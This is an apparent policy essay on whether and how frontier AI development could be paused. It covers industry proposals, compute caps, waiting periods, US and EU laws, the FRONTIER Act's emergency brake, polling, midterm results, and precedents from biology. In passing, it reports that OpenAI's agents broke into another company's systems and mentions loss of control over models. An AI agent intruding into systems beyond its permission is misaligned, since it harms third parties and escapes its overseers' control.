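Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that their preferred way of pacing AI research will be impossible without preparation now. They expect frightened politicians to turn to cruder measures instead, such as the ban on new data centres that some have already proposed. That is a good argument for preparing, whatever one thinks of a pause. But the programme is a weak way to bind anyone, because its incentives have to compete with the profits from carrying on. IFP also accepts that AI research paced in this way could still advance much faster than it does today.

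One reader saw a contradiction in Fist and Khan's article because it also calls for extending America's lead, which presumably means continuing to accelerate. But export controls can extend the lead without acceleration, and America must have a lead before it can use it up by pausing.

### What the two leading companies would accept

Amodei used to think it was too early for strong rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He therefore supported transparency laws first. In June he asked for rules closer to those for aviation safety, with mandatory tests and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, but said stronger measures should wait until they were needed.

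Five months later he wanted the government to be able to block training as well. His November essay sets out five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal work that posed an unacceptable risk.
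- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- A new model significantly more capable than the last would go through a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before anyone could use it to improve future frontier models.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of models that crossed them without matching safety and security.

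Even Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that the last power would not be limited to models that pose an imminent danger. Amodei rejects a pause, but this principle could lead to one. If no company could meet the requirements at a given threshold, every American company would have to stop there until one could.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Brockman want limits on superintelligence that rise as safety methods improve, and companies would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit lies, who would check it, or what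 would happen to a company that broke it. The companies would agree on the standards among themselves and governments would have no specific role, so almost nothing would hold companies to what they promised in advance.

### Counting chips or judging safety

One possible rule is a compute cap, which limits the computing power a company may spend on AI research or training. Amodei prefers a rule that blocks a model above a certain capability until its developer shows that it is safe enough.

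A cap is easier to check, because an inspector can count chips without understanding what they are producing, and two people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the count. Lifland prefers caps partly for this reason. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements about which models to block. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

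But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that rules based on a model's training compute may quickly go out of date, and that a regulator may find it hard to update them. They would regulate large AI developers as companies instead, whatever models they build. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a regulator trying to hold capability steady would have to cut a cap on training by two-thirds in the first year and to a ninth of its original size after two. Each cut would need a new decision, and its opponents would be richer each time.

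If a developer must prove that a model is safe, the model stays blocked when officials do nothing. Delay and deadlock then favour caution, which helps the rule survive pressure. But the pressure shifts to the people who judge the proof, who have to refuse a company with billions of dollars at stake. A cap could serve as a backstop in case they approve models too easily.

### What a waiting period would buy

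The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan are several times as long as the 14-day rule Anthropic has adopted for itself. The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the longer wait. Lifland reports that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

These numbers are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland calls both highly uncertain. He assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027, which is no longer realistic for a bill that Congress has yet to see. He also assumes that it applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's wait would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving in small steps. If the law defined a significant gain as 20 per cent on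 some test, ten steps of 10 per cent would raise a model's score to 2.6 times its starting level without triggering a wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that had completed its wait.

Even a five-month wait is far shorter than the years Lifland thinks safety requires. The rule might be more useful as the basis for a longer pause. Under Amodei's plan the agency could lengthen the wait substantially at its own discretion, so officials facing a frightening model could extend a wait that had already begun, at a company that already had procedures for it. The wait is also the closest thing in these proposals to an automatic trigger, since it would begin whenever a sufficiently improved model appeared.

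### What governments can stop today

Existing laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can fine a developer that ignores its framework, which gives the company's promises some legal force. But the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop.

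New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Amodei, who supported all three, describes them as transparency laws. The New York legislature's original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed that ban in later amendments.

The European Union has more power over releases. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that is on the European market. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could keep training a model in America and using it in its own laboratory. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year. For Anthropic in 2026, the maximum would be about $138 million,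 based on its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. If a company's revenue grows more than tenfold in a year, the maximum fine is less than 0.3 per cent of its current revenue.

The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is not binding. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditors might notice a dangerous training run early, but they could not stop it.

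| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Power to halt a release | Power to halt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None | None |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed | None; a transparency law | None; a transparency law |
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission, within the EU | None before a model reaches the market |
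| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | A government agency | A government agency |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal | The companies themselves | The companies themselves |

In Congress, too, several bills deal with releases rather than training. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would set up tests before deployment. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further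 and want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### The one bill with an emergency brake

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, is the most detailed attempt so far to let an official stop training. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as waiting in committee. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or release of a frontier model after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify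 the order, and could then go to court.

These are sensible protections against an arbitrary official, but they suit an emergency better than a long pause. The government would have to justify the halt again every three months, so a ten-year halt would take about 40 successive findings. If officials did nothing, training would resume. The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is also hard to meet. A human-level model that behaved well in tests might pose no imminent risk, though the successor it helped to build might. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the related complaint that, under the bill, a developer would have to report any loss of control over a model even if nobody came to harm, but the government could act only on large events.

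The bill's fines are small compared with the money at stake. A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day for each violation, so six weeks of defiance, counted as one violation, would cost at most $420 million. By the earlier estimate, freezing its growth for six weeks would cost Anthropic about $17 billion, or 40 times as much. A year earlier, the freeze would have cost about a fourteenth of that sum, and the same fine would have equalled a third of the loss. A fixed fine therefore deters less as the temptation to defy an order grows. The bill also makes wilful violations criminal, which would probably frighten executives more. A fine tied to current revenue, or a large deposit that the company forfeits if it breaks the rule, would remain a better deterrent as the stakes rise.

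Under another clause of the bill, licensed auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the summary defines as one at which the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This test would allow more risk for a more valuable model. A human-level model would be very valuable, so the same benefits that would tempt people to continue would also make the test easier to pass.

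### Who decides, and by what measure

A trigger needs a number that people can measure and an official willing to act on it. OpenAI's candidate for the number is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model's average prediction error, or loss, is measured in natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^loss.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. That is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as unsure of what comes next as someone guessing a coin toss. Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities would be.

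Perplexity is a single figure that improves smoothly, so a limit on it could be precise. But OpenAI calculated its figures on samples of its own internal code, which outsiders can't see, and other laboratories use different data. Worse, training after the first stage can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage, so a company could obey the limit while its systems became far better at research. Pachocki accepts that other measures are needed alongside it.

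A threshold chosen years ahead can also fail by triggering a pause too early. Suppose that in 2023 a legislature had ordered a pause once AI wrote 90 per cent of a leading company's code. By Anthropic's count, that happened in September 2026, but few people would say that human-level AI arrived then. Politicians would probably have scrapped the trigger, and the next one would have been harder to pass. Amodei's old worry about laws that miss the real risks applies here, and is a good reason to write the duty to stop into law early but let an agency revise the measurements.

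That gives the agency a great deal of power, and neither leading company has said much about how it would work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques the policy framework that OpenAI published in June. It found that OpenAI had specified how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements or assessors the whole scheme would depend on.

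In the American proposals, the official who could order a halt usually works in the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI and answers to the president. President Trump told other leaders in November that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" superintelligence. A law that permits a halt has no effect if the official it empowers doesn't want one. Governments faced a similar problem with inflation, and many made their central banks independent so that politicians facing an election couldn't order a cut in interest rates. An AI regulator with fixed terms and its own budget might resist pressure in the same way, though no central bank has had to shut down its country's most valuable industry.

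### Whether the rule would survive

No Congress can bind the next one, so a law passed in 2027 could be repealed in 2029. Still, repealing a law is harder than rewriting a company policy. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature, so a minority could protect an existing rule for years. A minority can also use the 60-vote requirement to keep the rule from passing in the first place. The best reason to legislate before the stakes rise is that the obstacles that protect the industry today would protect the pause once it was law.

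Congress can also override the states. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a tax bill, described in Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, a House draft revived the idea in June 2026 and added duties for frontier developers, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the override a "non-starter". The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting in this field.

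According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework would accept a federal override of state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict. By November, Amodei wanted any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. Both measures could help a pause hold because no single politician could lift every restraint on the industry at once. California could keep its rule after Washington repealed its own, and the Commerce Secretary can't tell a judge how to rule in a lawsuit. But liability applies only after someone has been harmed, which is too late in the worst cases.

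### Rules that suit the leaders

Many critics doubt the motives behind such rules. Hot Air argues that Amodei's law would protect the big American companies from competitors while China carried on. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a market leader writes an industry's rules to suit itself. Critics gained another reason for suspicion in October 2026, when somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is happening in front of a public that distrusts the industry.

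Altman acknowledged this danger in July, when he said the hard part was finding a way to slow down that wouldn't let the largest developers shut out competitors or look like collusion, Inc. Russia reported. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. For this reason, Amodei believes some useful forms of coordination would need government support, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. Altman wrote in September that companies could begin without legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal.

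Whether a rule entrenches the leading companies depends on its design. Expensive tests and audits burden small companies most, unless the law exempts them. The FRONTIER Act would require permanent outside assessment only of developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, thresholds no start-up will reach. A ceiling on capability reduces the leaders' advantage, because they have to stop there while others catch up. A waiting period also hurts the company with the best model most.

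Established companies might help a rule last. Those that have paid for auditors and secure data centres don't want newcomers to avoid the expense, so they lobby to keep the requirement. But they would have no such reason to defend a ceiling that stopped their own training. Under pressure when AI reached human level, the leading companies might well keep the audits and ask Congress to lift the ceiling.

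## Would public pressure to stop outgrow the pressure to continue?

If the leading companies asked Congress to lift a ceiling on AI, its members would also have to consider voters, whose interests are different. A founder with billions of dollars in shares would lose a fortune if AI development stopped. Most voters would miss out on a better model, and their pension funds would lose some money. But they share the danger, and many expect AI to take jobs. The best reply to the objection is therefore that public anger over lost work and visible accidents may grow faster than profits.

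Voters can't halt a training run themselves, but they can raise F, the penalty for continuing, by electing politicians who will pass and enforce laws. Even if most people dislike AI, politicians will do this only if they believe they could lose their seats over the issue.

### What people tell pollsters

Americans favoured caution well before the security incidents of 2026. In an Axios Harris poll in May 2025, 77 per cent said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In a Gallup survey that September, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, as Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports. In a December poll of 1,001 registered voters, about eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the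 risks over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

Those questions are easy to agree with, since hardly anyone favours carelessness. By September 2026 pollsters were asking more directly about slowing or pausing AI. The results below come from Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

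| Poll | Who answered | Question, paraphrased | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | More than 2,000 adults in each of six Western countries | Is AI good enough now, so that development should pause to reduce the risks, or should it continue for significant benefits? | Pause: 45 to 51 per cent; continue: 31 to 40 per cent |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Should AI development slow down or stop completely? | Slow down; very few wanted a complete stop |
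| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good: 55 per cent; bad: 13 per cent |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | Too fast: 64 per cent; about right: 27 per cent; too slowly: 8 per cent |

About half the people in the Politico poll chose a pause, yet in the same week CBS found that hardly anyone wanted AI stopped. The wording probably explains much of the difference. The Politico question suggested that AI is already good enough, in which case people would lose little from a pause. "Stopping AI completely" sounds more like giving up the chatbots people already use. A halt that left existing systems in use would be closer to the pause Politico described, so the Politico figure is more relevant, though the question made a pause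 sound attractive.

Competition with China complicates these answers. Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44 per cent supported a pause and 40 per cent wanted to continue, but nearly half thought America shouldn't fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks, InfoCom reported. But in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead, and 23 per cent thought the opposite. None of the questions in the table specified whether China would stop too, so we can learn little from them about how many Americans would accept stopping alone.

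The incidents of 2026 seem to have changed few minds. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. In samples of this size, a three-point rise could be chance. About four in five people already preferred caution in 2025, so there weren't many left to persuade. A worse accident could still make people care more about an opinion they already hold, and that would matter more in an election than a few more points of agreement.

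### What people vote on

In October 2026, 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). Supporters of Democratic candidates were more likely to call AI very important (54 per cent) than supporters of Republican ones (34 per cent).

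Many voters in the midterm elections on 3 November also expected harm from AI but did not make it a priority. In the AP Voter Poll of about 100,000 voters, roughly six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called it a crucial factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Even if everyone in that quarter expected harm from AI, more than half of the voters who expected harm did not consider it crucial.

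Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several winners had campaigned against data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won the Senate seat by 50 per cent to 45. Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium on data centres, won the governorship of Texas, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). But prices had risen by 3.7 per cent in a year and two-thirds of voters blamed Trump's policies for inflation, so Democrats would probably have done well anyway. Keith Durkin, an Ohio Northern University professor who studies public opinion on data centres, warned against reading too much into the results.

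Politicians may still conclude that AI is dangerous to their careers. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey's promise that technology executives would need "to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". An inquiry can establish what a company knew about its models, which would help justify a law, but the inquiry alone would not stop AI development. The new House will also include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado.

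### Jobs

Job loss is the fear most likely to turn dislike of AI into votes. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in March, found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Gallup (2026) also found that most expect fewer jobs over the next decade. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

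AI became widely feared and unpopular before it had put many people out of work. American unemployment was 4.2 per cent at the time of the midterms. Economists have found little displacement overall, though they disagree about the young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The Budget Lab at Yale reported the same year that it could see no disruption in the labour market as a whole since ChatGPT appeared. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which used Danish records, found almost no change in earnings or hours. All three studies concern models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are poor guides to what human-level AI would do.

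If that changed, AI would quickly become a higher priority for voters. If one worker in twenty lost their job to AI and couldn't find another, unemployment would more than double to about 9 per cent, close to its peak after the 2008 financial crisis. AI would then be an economic issue, and the economy is already what voters care about most.

Public pressure to stop may grow too late to affect a pause at human level. A company that develops an AI able to do skilled work can use it in its own laboratory that week, while an insurance company may need years to reorganise its offices around it. AI research could therefore be among the first jobs to be automated, and a more capable system could exist before most of the layoffs that would have made people demand a halt.

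A pause at human level also wouldn't give anyone their job back, because the AI systems that replaced workers would stay on sale. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota quoted by the Los Angeles Times, imagines self-driving trucks running on the motorway around the clock. A law against driverless trucks would protect him better than a ban on training new frontier models, unless the ban came before AI could drive his truck. An early pause would therefore serve workers better, because it would protect the jobs AI can't yet do. Once AI can do them, displaced workers have more reason to demand limits on its use, or compensation, than a halt to research.

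### Data centres as a target

Opponents of AI have had the most success against data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some of these measures apply for only 180 days, or only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity, but others are severe. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters in Kansas approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can lift it.

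These measures have hardly slowed the industry. Local governments had enacted more than 300 bans by November, but the bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. That is about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that developers expect to bring online by 2027. The new limits may have more effect on projects not yet approved.

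Most of the residents were worried about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland rather than trying to pause AI, so it would be unfair to judge their votes by whether they paused it. Still, opposition to data centres overlaps with opposition to AI. The exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) show that people who think AI does more harm than good also oppose a data centre in their community, and that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. A politician looking for a popular way to act against AI would naturally start by opposing data centres.

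Fist and Khan say that public pressure in a crisis could produce "ill-thought-out or even draconian policies". Their example is a ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also keep AI from being useful elsewhere. A pause is supposed to slow only the research. Under a ban, a company could even move chips from serving customers to training new models, so the public would lose useful services while the dangerous work continued.

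Limits on electricity and water are also a poor way to limit computing power. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site just under a 25-megawatt limit could hold nearly 18,000 of them. That is more than a thousand times the monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their giant ones face delays. The limits may also enrich the owners of sites that are already approved, who face fewer competitors and may be able to charge higher rents.

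Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely might accept all this. A national ban would at least slow the growth of computing power, and Congress might pass one even if it could not agree on anything more precise. But a ban that burdens ordinary users would be easier to repeal, and its failure could discredit a better-designed pause.

### The industry's money

Two groups did most of the AI industry's electoral spending in 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its rival, Public First Action, wants stricter rules and had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives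 the results after the election:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still to be called | 10 of 17 |
| In the New York primary lost by Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates held safe seats. It did defeat Bores despite being outspent almost two to one, but the victory also lost the group support. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic funder later left. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks put only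 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. They had pulled back once they saw how the public felt.

Heavy spending also failed to overcome voter anger in other races. Miller and colleagues report that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. Some politicians also accept donors' support without adopting their views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

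But the industry has spent little of what it could. The two groups' combined $205 million is less than Anthropic takes in in a day at its October run rate, and by the earlier estimate a six-week freeze in growth would cost Anthropic alone about 80 times that sum. If a halt looked likely, the companies could afford a campaign far larger than any American election has seen. Anthropic's donations wouldn't necessarily offset it, because they support oversight and Anthropic opposes a pause.

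The companies also have the easier task, because AI development continues unless Congress passes a law to stop it, which a Senate minority can block under the 60-vote rule. Supporters of a pause would need a willing president too, and then officials willing to enforce the law for as long as the pause lasts. The public would therefore have to want a pause much more than the industry wants to continue before Congress acted.

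### When a halt would threaten people's incomes

Some opponents of a pause think the industry's position with voters will also strengthen over time. Supporters of a pause usually say that they welcome technology and economic growth and are making an exception for one dangerous invention. Opponents reply that this will become harder to believe as AI supplies more of the growth. If AI can substitute for human labour, simple economic models predict that growth will become at least ten times as fast, with nearly all of it due to AI. Stopping AI would then be almost the same as stopping technology. Opponents compare a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most of the inventions that later depended on it.

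The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a pause leaves existing systems in use. If engineers in 1900 had stopped designing better generators, builders could still have spent decades wiring houses and factories. What a pause costs depends on how much growth comes from new models and how much from wider use of old ones. If AI supplies a percentage points of yearly growth, and existing systems would keep supplying a fraction k of that during a pause, then

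growth lost = a × (1 − k).

Building data centres is now the main driver of American growth, and companies would build fewer if no better models were coming. Suppose that AI supplies 1 point of growth today and that a quarter of it would survive a pause. Growth would fall by 0.75 points. Now suppose that at human level AI supplies 8 of 10 points, and that three-quarters would survive because businesses would still have so much work to hand over to existing models. Growth would fall by 2 points, but the economy would still grow by 8 per cent a year. Voters who were getting richer that fast might not miss the other 2 points.

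These numbers are invented, and k would fall as the pause went on. After ten years, most businesses would have adopted the old systems and growth would have slowed, while everyone knew that better AI was available. A cap on chips could make growth slow sooner, because it would also slow the training of robots. The dependence argument is therefore stronger against keeping a long pause than against starting one.

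Pensions already depend on AI through share prices. About 40 per cent of American shares rest on optimism about AI. If a halt cut the value of those AI-dependent shares in half, a pension fund with half its money in American shares would lose a tenth of its assets, and savers would feel the loss at once.

Public budgets would come to depend on AI later. The American government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls, and only about a tenth from taxes on company profits. If AI replaced many workers, the government would collect less from wages while paying more in benefits, and would probably turn to taxing AI companies and their customers. A pause would still leave those companies with income to tax, so it would hurt the budget mainly if the government had already borrowed or promised pensions on the assumption that AI profits would keep rising.

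Households could become dependent in the same way. Trump has made AI data centres pay an "energy dividend" to the communities around them, a small early case of residents getting money from AI. The dividend didn't stop voters from opposing data centres, but a family that had lost its wages and lived on such payments would be more careful about doing so. Half of Americans already say AI is good for them personally, though most think it is bad for society.

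The will to stop may therefore be strongest for a few years, after AI has taken many jobs but before governments have arranged to share the proceeds. Generous benefits would help the people who receive them, but they would also remove much of the anger that could have supported a pause.

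## Have societies given up valuable technologies before?

Critics object that nobody will stop developing AI just when it becomes most valuable. Human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test this directly, but people have faced similar choices about other technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argues that restraint is more common than people assume. She lists valuable technologies that societies have slowed or given up over worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and a good deal of medical research. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

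Grace also thinks the economic incentive to develop a new technology is weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She argues that an AI that would probably destroy its makers is worthless to them, so they have no economic reason to build it, but this argument applies only to makers who believe in the danger.

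Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *The future of AI is already written*. They accept that people can delay or regulate a technology, but think they can't prevent one that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. In their view, countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. They consider nuclear weapons the true test because those have no substitute. All three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in calling automation inevitable.

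Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that nobody could disprove the claim that societies never give up decisive technologies, because its defenders can say that any technology people left unbuilt wasn't decisive. A fairer test is to ask what each technology was worth at the time to the people who stopped it.

### Two pauses in biology

By 1973 biologists could splice genes from one species into bacteria of another. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to halt two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as giving self-copying DNA new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second as joining such DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone complied. In February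 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to resume the work under strict rules.

No law required any of this. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its 1976 guidelines.

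Those who stood to gain from continuing were mainly the scientists, who wanted to make discoveries. They expected drugs and better crops to follow, and Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning during the moratorium, but nobody had a product to sell. Stopping also served the scientists' interests. According to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), accounts from the conference suggest that they feared outsiders would impose stricter rules if they appeared unwilling to give anything up. Berg writes that the participants did not want to leave the rules to others.

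An earlier pause by Berg's laboratory alone was less successful. The group stopped some of its experiments in 1971, but *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how rapid breakthroughs soon overtook the pause. A single AI company that paused would face the same problem.

Once gene splicing became a business, the remaining limits came under pressure. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had supported the moratorium but campaigned against regulation from 1975, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had considered banning the technique. By 1982, *Asilomar Goes Underground* reports, the biotechnology company Biogen was negotiating with the city for a plant that would grow modified bacteria at 100 times the permitted scale. The NIH had meanwhile relaxed its rules, which *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of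 Genome Edited Crops* attributes to a better understanding of the risks. The experiments had proved safe, so relaxing the rules was reasonable, and it is hard to tell how much commercial pressure contributed.

The American pause on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, was longer but narrower. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The research might have helped people prepare for pandemics, but it earned almost nothing, and the pause mainly hurt a small number of virologists. Laboratories abroad or with private money could continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review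 for such experiments. In May 2025, President Trump again suspended funding for dangerous research of this kind.

### Bans that lasted

Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, has elsewhere divided moratoriums into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. He puts both biology pauses in the first group, and human cloning and atmospheric nuclear tests in the second. One difference is that the biologists were waiting for something they could produce, such as safety rules or a review procedure. An AI pause would have to wait for good evidence of safety, which nobody yet knows how to produce, so some people fear that the pause would never end.

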